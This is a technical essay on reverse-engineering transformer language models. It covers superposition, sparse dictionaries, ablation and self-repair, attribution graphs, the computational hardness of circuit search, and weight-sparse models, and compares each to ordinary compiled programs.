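An analyst has to work out what the numbers in a network's state stand for, whether the network runs its layers once or in a loop. Like that state, a compiled program's memory has no variable names, but each variable has an address. If one instruction writes to bytes 64–67 and a later one reads them, both probably use the same variable, and a write to byte 200 doesn't affect it. A reverse engineer can therefore often find the boundaries between variables before knowing what any of them means.

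The residual stream has no such boundaries. Components read from and add to the whole vector, so one read in GPT-3 can involve all 12,288 numbers. A variable is therefore a direction in the vector's space instead of a location in memory. Interpretability researchers use the term "features" for the properties that a network represents this way.

Directions at right angles work much like addresses, because adding a vector along one doesn't change what a component reads along another. GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for only 12,288 such directions, but its unembedding alone has a separate direction for each of about 50,000 tokens.

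Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a single decoder must be able to recover every feature with little error. Without this condition, the definition would also cover features mixed together beyond recovery.

### The arithmetic of interference

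Suppose a network assigns its features random directions, each a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Each coordinate is typically about 1/√d in size, so the dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each about 1/d in size. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √d × 1/d = 1/√d in size. For d = 12,288, that is about 0.009.

If directions can overlap slightly, a space can hold far more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage's post on the blog Made of Bugs mentions that the number of almost perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. By a standard bound, among ten trillion random directions in GPT-3's state, most likely no two would overlap by more than 0.1.

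The overlaps matter when many features are active together. If feature i has the value f_i and the direction w_i, the state is h = Σ f_i w_i. Reading feature 1 gives

w_1 · h = f_1 + Σ f_i (w_1 · w_i), summed over the other features.

The second term is interference. If k other features are active with a value of 1, it adds up k numbers of about 1/√d with random signs, which typically gives √(k/d). Suppose the network has a million features and treats any reading above 0.5 as "active":

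| Other features active | Typical noise | Inactive features that would read as active |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.015 on average |
| 300 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | about 40,000 |

Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The total number of features matters much less. Language fits the sparsity requirement well, because most of what a model learns is irrelevant to most tokens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with a modest public presence, each of whom presumably comes up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

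Interference can be much larger in the worst case than in the typical one. If 100 overlaps of 0.009 all have the same sign, they add up to 0.9, which is almost as large as the signal. This is extremely rare on ordinary inputs, but it can weaken proofs that must cover all inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs that cause it. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small adversarial changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

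A nonlinear step can remove some of the interference. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which stores two yes-or-no features, A and B, in the single number h = A − B. ReLU(h) then gives A, and ReLU(−h) gives B. This works unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and both read as absent. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of inputs. A linear reading can account for at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

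### What small networks learn

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs, so they knew all the features in advance. Each feature was 0 with a chosen probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list of features x into a shorter vector h and then restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

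Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers had marked as more important.

With dense features, the network represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by using overlapping directions. For example, when five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, it stored them in two dimensions as the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

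In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the number of features per dimension did not change gradually with sparsity. It stayed at two over a wide range of sparsity, where the features had formed opposite pairs, like A and B above.

In a further experiment, a network had to compute with features as well as store them. It had 40 neurons and had to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network without superposition needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons.

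The researchers worked out part of the method in a smaller case, where two features share a neuron with input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but an incorrect 4 to the second. When the second feature is −1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the second output and an incorrect but much smaller 0.25 to the first. Whenever the first feature would disturb the second output, another neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. An analyst who looked only at the shared neuron would wrongly conclude that the first feature strongly drives the second output.

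These experiments showed that superposition can arise in ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their setup.

### Computing with overlapping features

To be useful, a layer must compute new features from the ones it receives. Theorists have studied this mainly with the logical AND. A single neuron can compute the AND of two yes-or-no features as ReLU(A + B − 1), but using one neuron for every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons.

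Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to share neurons between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, and give it a bias of −1 so that it activates only if at least two of them are active.
2. To read "A and B", average all the neurons connected to both A and B.

If A and B are both active, every neuron in that average outputs at least 1. If A and C are active instead, only the few neurons that also happen to be connected to C respond, so the average stays close to 0. The error shrinks like 1/√d for a layer of d neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons. When the inputs themselves are in superposition, the number of neurons needed for a fixed error grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features.

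Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that clean up the signals. They sketch a proof that a network of width d can then imitate a sparse logic circuit of width about d^1.5. For d = 12,288, that is 1.4 million gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many pairwise ANDs a network can compute. The network's design is fixed, and its parameters must be able to select any ordered list of m ANDs. Specifying one such list takes about m log m bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² parameters, so with a fixed number of bits per parameter, m can't be much more than n²/log n. At a width of 12,288, this limit is on the order of ten million, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open.

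| Result | Number of features at width n | Error |
|---|---|---|
| storage alone | grows exponentially with n | small if few are active |
| limit on computation (Adler and Shavit) | about n²/log n | holds even if the network may make some errors |
| explicit design (Adler and Shavit) | about n²/log² n | none, if few inputs are active |
| deep circuits (Hänni and colleagues) | about n^1.5 | small, except on a negligible share of inputs |

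A layer can thus store far more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues stress that this limit on computation applies to designs that can be set to any task in the family, and a network built for one task may need fewer neurons.

The constructions also aren't practical designs. For a million separate inputs, Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in Hänni and colleagues' formula for the width is 25 billion. Taken literally with an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives a width of 2.5 trillion neurons, whereas using one neuron for each pair of inputs would take only 500 billion.

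It is less clear how trained networks compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy version of the pairwise-AND task, unlike the sparse random connections in the theoretical design. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a similar task, in which Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. The network had a lower error than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the task accidentally mixed the features and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

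Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on a version without the mixing. When trained to minimize squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When trained to minimize the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Whether training finds shared computation therefore depends on details of the task and the objective.

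Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer makes the AND of every pair of variables readable even if its weights are random. This further complicates analysis, because an analyst may be able to read "legal text and written in French" from a layer even though nothing later in the network uses that combination.

### Recovering the variables with sparse dictionaries

If a state is a sum of a few directions from a long list, an analyst can try to recover the list from many recorded states. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network trained on the states h of the network under study:

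z = f(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The vector z has many more entries than h, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero. The entries are called latents rather than features because it isn't certain that they match the network's features. Each column of D is one latent's direction, and training also brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A later dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were in use.

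The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, and it doesn't seem to disappear as dictionaries grow. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On this curve, the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317) for a dictionary of n latents, which is 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The curve approaches 19% as n grows, but that limit is an extrapolation.

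Variance is also a poor guide to what affects the model's output. In a 2026 experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part was a combination of 16 directions chosen for their effect on the model's later words, and it held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of it. Still, the result means that a dictionary with a reconstruction error of 20% could be missing almost nothing important or nearly everything important.

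A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) created artificial states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. Two common types of dictionary accounted for about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the directions. A third type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same test. In a real network, the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't check a dictionary this way.

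The same researchers also trained dictionaries on real models while freezing some of the dictionaries' parameters at their random initial values. These scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. Tests that intervene in the model can be more demanding. When Makelov and colleagues (2025) edited latents to control how GPT-2 completed a particular kind of sentence, a dictionary with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

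Sparsity itself can distort the list. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that activates on words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" also carried the first-letter information, so that word needed one active latent instead of two. When the researchers removed the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. If an analyst had labeled the first latent "starts with S", the label would be wrong for words like "short".

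Makelov and colleagues showed the opposite problem, in which a dictionary divides features too finely. They created data with two true features and compared a dictionary of two latents with one of 1,000. The larger dictionary scored better on the usual training objective at most settings, although 998 of its latents corresponded to nothing in the data.

Even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them unclear. An analyst can estimate how strongly an earlier feature affects a later one by reading the weight matrix along their two directions. But other features overlap with both directions, so the result includes some of their connections too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such spurious connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs, which explain single examples,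 to an account of the whole model. They found that for one feature in a one-layer language model, the real and spurious connections appear to overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them, though they describe their confidence in these results as low.

So the data-flow graph, though exact for individual numbers, is blurred between features, and those are the connections an analyst wants to know.

### Superposition and control flow

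Recurrent networks also have superposition, so a transformer's lack of loops does not cause it. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on small recurrent networks that had to repeat each input after a delay. Much of the analysis concerned networks with a state of only two numbers, which had to store every feature for every time step still waiting for output. These networks handled five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step and two with a delay of two steps. With a delay of one step, the two numbers had to hold six values, one for each of the three features at each of two time steps. A loop can therefore make superposition worse, because information from different times has to share the same space.

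In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, the same loop-free network gave each feature its own dimension or packed several features into shared dimensions, depending on how sparse the data was. So the absence of loops doesn't produce superposition either.

Visible control flow might still help somewhat, but it wouldn't separate variables in superposition, because they share the same space at the same moment. Compilers also make variables share space, since a processor has only a few registers, but they let two variables share a register if the program never needs both at once. A reverse engineer can usually tell these variables apart quickly, because the current position in the code determines which one the register holds.

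Branches could reduce sharing, however. If French text ran through one set of neurons and program code through another, fewer features would have to share each neuron. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models for this reason, and the earlier findings on neurons inside experts fit the prediction. But all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, where features still have to share dimensions.

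### When the units are wrong

Some of what looks like superposition may come from the analyst's choice of variables. Suppose a layer stores two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of the same two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the coordinates separates them. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are therefore weak evidence of superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that training can produce such neurons by chance even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

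Treating one variable as several can also inflate the count of variables. Engels and colleagues reported that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. Counting each day as a separate feature gives seven directions in two dimensions, with an overlap of 0.62 between neighbors if they are evenly spaced. There is no superposition if we count "day of the week" as a single two-dimensional variable. A reverse engineer would make a similar mistake by reading a number from 0 to 6 as seven separate yes-or-no flags.

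When Engels and colleagues replaced the circular part of the state, the models' answers to simple calendar questions changed, which supports treating the circular part as one variable. But Shi and colleagues point out that a circle can also arise when a network compresses several correlated features. They add that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in trained models comes from superposition.

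Another option is to divide up the weights instead of the states. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the originals. They looked for a decomposition in which only a few pieces matter at each token. The number of pieces in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000, whether they allowed half as many as in their main experiment or four times as many. In the sparse dictionaries they used for comparison, the number of latents in use grew with dictionary size. The stable count suggests that the pieces depend more on the network than on the analyst's settings.

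The decomposition is still incomplete. It should be possible to remove any combination of the pieces that the method marks as unimportant for a given token without changing the output much. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for exceptions and found some combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

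## Every component contributes on every input

If the ten-line program at the start receives a list of positive numbers, line 6 never runs, so an analyst who wants to know how that run produced its total can ignore that line. This helps far more in large programs, where opening a file usually doesn't run the error handling, most of the menu code or the code for other file formats. Reverse engineers use this by recording which code runs with and without a certain action, such as pressing a button. Code that appears in only one of the two recordings is a good place to start reading.

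Apart from expert routing, a transformer uses every attention head and every neuron on every token. It therefore runs the same instructions on any two texts of the same length, and the analyst has to work out from the computed values which heads and neurons matter.

### Why small terms can't simply be dropped

Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has 96 attention heads and 49,152 neurons, for a total of 9,216 heads and 4,718,592 neurons. The transformer program on the blog Made of Bugs adds up the outputs of all of them. An analyst can ignore a ReLU neuron for any token where it is off, because it adds exactly zero, but a GELU neuron's output is almost never exactly zero.

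The final state is the sum of everything the components have added to it, so each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. This is exact if the analyst holds the scale factor of the last normalization step fixed. Each term is that component's direct effect on the logit, so a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on "Paris" raises the "Paris" logit by 0.5.

An analyst who keeps only the largest terms can't tell from the size of the others whether it is safe to drop them as a group, because many small effects can add up to a large one. Suppose that 10,000 components each have a direct effect of 0.01 on the difference between two logits, with random signs. Most of these effects cancel, but their sum is still typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1 in size, enough to change the odds between the two tokens by a factor of 2.7. If 51% of the effects are positive instead of half, their sum averages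 2. With random signs, effects of 0.01 from all of GPT-3's neurons would typically add up to about 22.

Some components contribute much more than others to a given prediction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe the importance of components as extremely heavy-tailed and find that attention heads have large direct effects on only a small share of tokens. A few components may therefore explain much of a particular prediction, but different ones may matter for the next token, and nobody can identify them without first computing every component's contribution.

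### All routes at once

Direct effects leave out what components do to each other. Each attention layer and each MLP reads the state x and adds its output f(x), so the new state is x + f(x). If the next one computes g, the state becomes

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

If g were linear, the last term of x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) would equal g(x) + g(f(x)). The result would be a sum over four routes: through neither step, through f only, through g only, or through f and then g. GPT-3 has 192 such steps, two per layer, so the same expansion gives 2^192 routes, or about 6 × 10^57. Real layers aren't linear, so the expansion is exact only if the analyst freezes the nonlinear parts, such as the attention weights, at their values for a particular text.

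Compiled programs can also have exponentially many paths, but each run takes only one, and a debugger shows which. A forward pass uses all its routes at once and adds up the results. The computer doesn't have to calculate each route separately, because each layer works on the running total. The number of routes is a problem only for someone trying to find out which ones produced the answer.

Most routes probably contribute very little to the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 study of image classifiers that add up layer outputs in the same way. The study found that most of the routes that matter are short, and that the networks behave like collections of shallower ones. But GPT-3 has 1,179,809 routes that go through at most three of its 192 steps, even without counting the heads and neurons inside each step separately.

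### Removing a component to see what it did

A programmer can often find out what a function does by disabling it and seeing what breaks. Interpretability researchers call the same experiment ablation. They can't just skip an attention head, because later layers were trained with its output in the sum, so they usually replace its output with the average or with its output on an unrelated text.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used ablation to study how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model nearly always gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The researchers traced this to 26 heads that together find the names, exclude the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Three of the heads, the Name Movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

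When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. The researchers selected the eight with the strongest effect and called them Backup Name Movers. They also found two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the intact model, so part of the sum cancels out.

Removing one part at a time can be misleading. GPT-2 small still did the task well when the researchers removed any single MLP layer except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together. An analyst who had only tested the layers individually might have concluded that none of the later ones mattered.

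On its own, the 26-head circuit reproduces 87% of the gap between the names. A simpler circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads came even closer to the full model, so a good match doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model changed in the same way when the same heads were removed from both. They did when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56.

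The circuit still helped predict a mistake. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should cause errors. In such sentences the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra repetition.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally reduce the leading token's logit reduced it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these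 changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. They define self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit expected from a head's direct effect, minus the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

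Part of the repair comes from layer normalization, which divides the state by a measure of its length. Removing a head often makes the state shorter, so the division shrinks everything else less. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head leaves everything else 2% larger after normalization. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the drop is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

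Much of the rest often comes from a few neurons that had been counteracting the head and stop when the head is removed. The neurons involved depend on the text. For one head in a small model, the researchers took the tokens with the most repair and listed, for each token, the ten neurons that contributed most to it. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

Ordinary programs have backups too, but a branch usually marks where the program switches to one, and an analyst can read the branch's condition. In a transformer, the later components always run, without a branch to select them, and removing a head changes their outputs by changing their inputs. So if removing a head barely affects the result, the head may be irrelevant, or it may be important and have a substitute.

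It isn't clear why self-repair exists. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers may each refine the current estimate of the answer, in which case a later layer would do work that an earlier one had left undone. They call this speculative and note that some basic kinds of heads don't seem to be repaired. Ablation also puts a model into states that text might never produce, so some of the repair may be a side effect of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about the search for circuits, because the most important components matter so much more than the others that they usually stand out even after partial repair.

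### Tracing contributions on one prompt

Researchers can also trace contributions without removing anything. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the attribution graph, which breaks down how a model at Anthropic produced one token after one prompt. They build it as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the MLPs, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the state at each layer and approximates the MLP outputs with a small number of active latents.
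2. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at the values they had.
3. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference as a separate error node, so that the totals match the original model exactly.
4. They draw an edge from each latent to each later one it affects. The strength of the edge is the first latent's activation times a weight that stays fixed for that prompt.
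5. They prune the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

With the nonlinear parts frozen, the input to each latent is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, but that sum is still very long. About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behavior by 20%, so the many small terms together account for some of the behavior. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand, and tens of thousands of edges.

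The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "36+59=" shows several calculations running in parallel. One works out that the last digit is 5, and others estimate the size of the sum. The results combine to give 95. When the researchers reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The last digit was wrong, but the size estimate was unaffected.

The graphs don't explain where an error node's value comes from, because error nodes have no incoming edges. Frozen attention weights show which information moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. The substitute may also work differently from the original. Without error nodes or freezing, the largest substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.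 Anthropic's researchers have said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the software's public release, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took.

An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that instead looks for one circuit per task. It records activations on many inputs and uses regression to predict each component from a few earlier ones. On a benchmark of 16 artificial cases and on the task with the two names, it was about as accurate as leading methods that rely on interventions, and much faster. However, it doesn't guarantee that the circuit behaves like the model. It also filters out weak connections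 by design, so it could miss an effect spread over thousands of them.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Better methods may not remove all of the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for circuits as a mathematical problem, using MLPs. In its simplest form, the problem gives a network, one input and a number u, and asks:

Is there a set of at most u neurons that produces the whole network's output when all other neurons are set to zero?

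This is NP-complete. A proposed circuit serves as its own certificate, since one run is enough to check it.

If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class contains problems of the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, the outputs match?" Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, because checking even one candidate means proving that it matches the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap helps explain why circuits that look right on test data often fail on other inputs.

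Finding a small circuit is hard even in a shallow network. To find a circuit of k neurons among n, an analyst can try every combination, which takes about n^k steps. For 10 neurons out of 1,000, that is 10^30. A method that took 2^k × n² steps would need only about a billion. Theorists call such a method fixed-parameter tractable because the exponential part depends only on a quantity that may be small. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. A fixed-parameter method for this problem would therefore imply one for a large class of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

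The evidence that no such method exists is weaker than it was when the paper appeared. The usual argument was that such a method would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes. W[1]-hard problems may still be intractable, but that belief now needs other support. The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP is still open.

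An easier but still useful goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron, known to the analyst, whose removal changes the output. An analyst can find one for a single input by putting the neurons in any order and keeping only the first k. The output is right with all the neurons and presumably wrong with none, so for some k, the first k neurons work and the first k − 1 don't. A binary search finds such a k in about log₂(n) tests for n neurons, which is 23 tests for 4.7 million neurons. But the circuit may contain millions of unnecessary neurons. Whether an equally efficient method exists for all inputs is an open question.

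Backups raise a related problem. An analyst might ask whether the output is preserved no matter which k neurons in a given set are removed. This question is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would again imply that P = NP. An analyst can check every subset of a small set, since 20 neurons have only about a million subsets. The 26 heads in the circuit for names have about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample.

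These theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Verification is also NP-complete, yet tools solve many instances of it, so the theorems alone don't show how hard the search is in practice.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably match a network on a whole region of inputs. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to try to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their procedure starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof succeeds.

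They compared this with the same procedure using ordinary tests on sample images. The components are neurons in the handwritten-digit network and filters (groups of neurons) in the other networks. "Holds" is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to the images.

| Network's task | Tested on samples: size | Holds | Time | Proved: size | Holds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
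| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
| aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, so a few extra components were enough to make a circuit work throughout the region rather than only on the samples. The sampling method left these components out because they made no noticeable difference on the sampled images. But these are small vision networks, and the proof method only works on models the verifier can handle.

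Hadad and colleagues also show why removing components one at a time can stop too early. Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components that a final step combines with XOR. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some one component breaks the circuit | components 1 to 5 |
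| locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | components 1, 2 and 3 |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | components 2 and 4 |
| cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | component 1 |

Components 2 and 3 both compute x₁ and cancel each other. Removing either one alone gives wrong answers, so each looks essential, but removing both changes nothing. The one-at-a-time procedure avoids this mistake if adding components can never break a working circuit. That provably holds, under a further technical condition, if the guarantee covers changes to the removed components' values as well as to the input. Even then, the procedure guarantees only a subset-minimal circuit, which may not be the smallest one.

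### Training with most connections removed

If dense connections make circuits hard to find, a model with far fewer connections should have simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also made the activations sparse, keeping only about a quarter of them nonzero.

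An analyst can ignore a zero weight on every input, much as they can ignore code that can never run. The remaining connections still operate on every token, and the forward pass remains straight-line code.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an automatic method searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task well with all other components fixed at their average values. The circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Neither model has loops or branches, so control flow can't explain the difference in size. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task dropped severely, so the remaining components didn't make up for the loss.

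One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

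The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because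 they looked simple, and each took about a day.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

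The researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They then changed a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and translated the change back to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect, and the researchers call both results preliminary.

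## Whether token-by-token generation is control flow

One forward pass produces only the scores for the next token. To generate a whole answer, a program outside the network repeatedly chooses a token from those scores, appends it to the text and runs another pass on the longer text. This loop, called autoregressive generation, may restore the control flow that a single pass lacks. Reed and colleagues had to make an exception for it when they described transformers as basic block programs.

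The outside program can either always choose the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that the forward pass is deterministic in both cases, and only the choice of token can be random.

### Three tests

Control flow does three things in an ordinary program, and each can serve as a test:

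1. **Selection.** A value computed during the run determines what the program computes next.
2. **Repetition.** The number of times a step repeats depends on the data.
3. **Carried state.** Each repetition starts from what earlier ones left behind.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers does all three. Here `a mod b` is the remainder when a is divided by b:

```
while b != 0:
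    a, b = b, a mod b
return a
```

A language model can carry out the same method in text. For 48 and 18 it would write:

```
48 18
18 12
12 6
6 0
```

Then it stops, and the answer is 6. If each number is one token and the first line is the prompt, the model needs seven passes, six for the remaining numbers and one for the stop token, a special vocabulary entry that ends the text.

The example passes the selection test in one sense. After the model writes the remainder 12, it divides 18 by 12, and a different remainder would have led to a different division or to none. But the network runs the same instructions whatever the remainder is, so it is debatable whether this counts as a branch.

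Token-by-token generation more clearly involves repetition, since the number of passes can depend on the values in the prompt. The prompt "90 45" needs one division and three passes, while "89 55" needs nine divisions and 19 passes. Both prompts are two tokens long, so a single pass would do the same amount of work on each.

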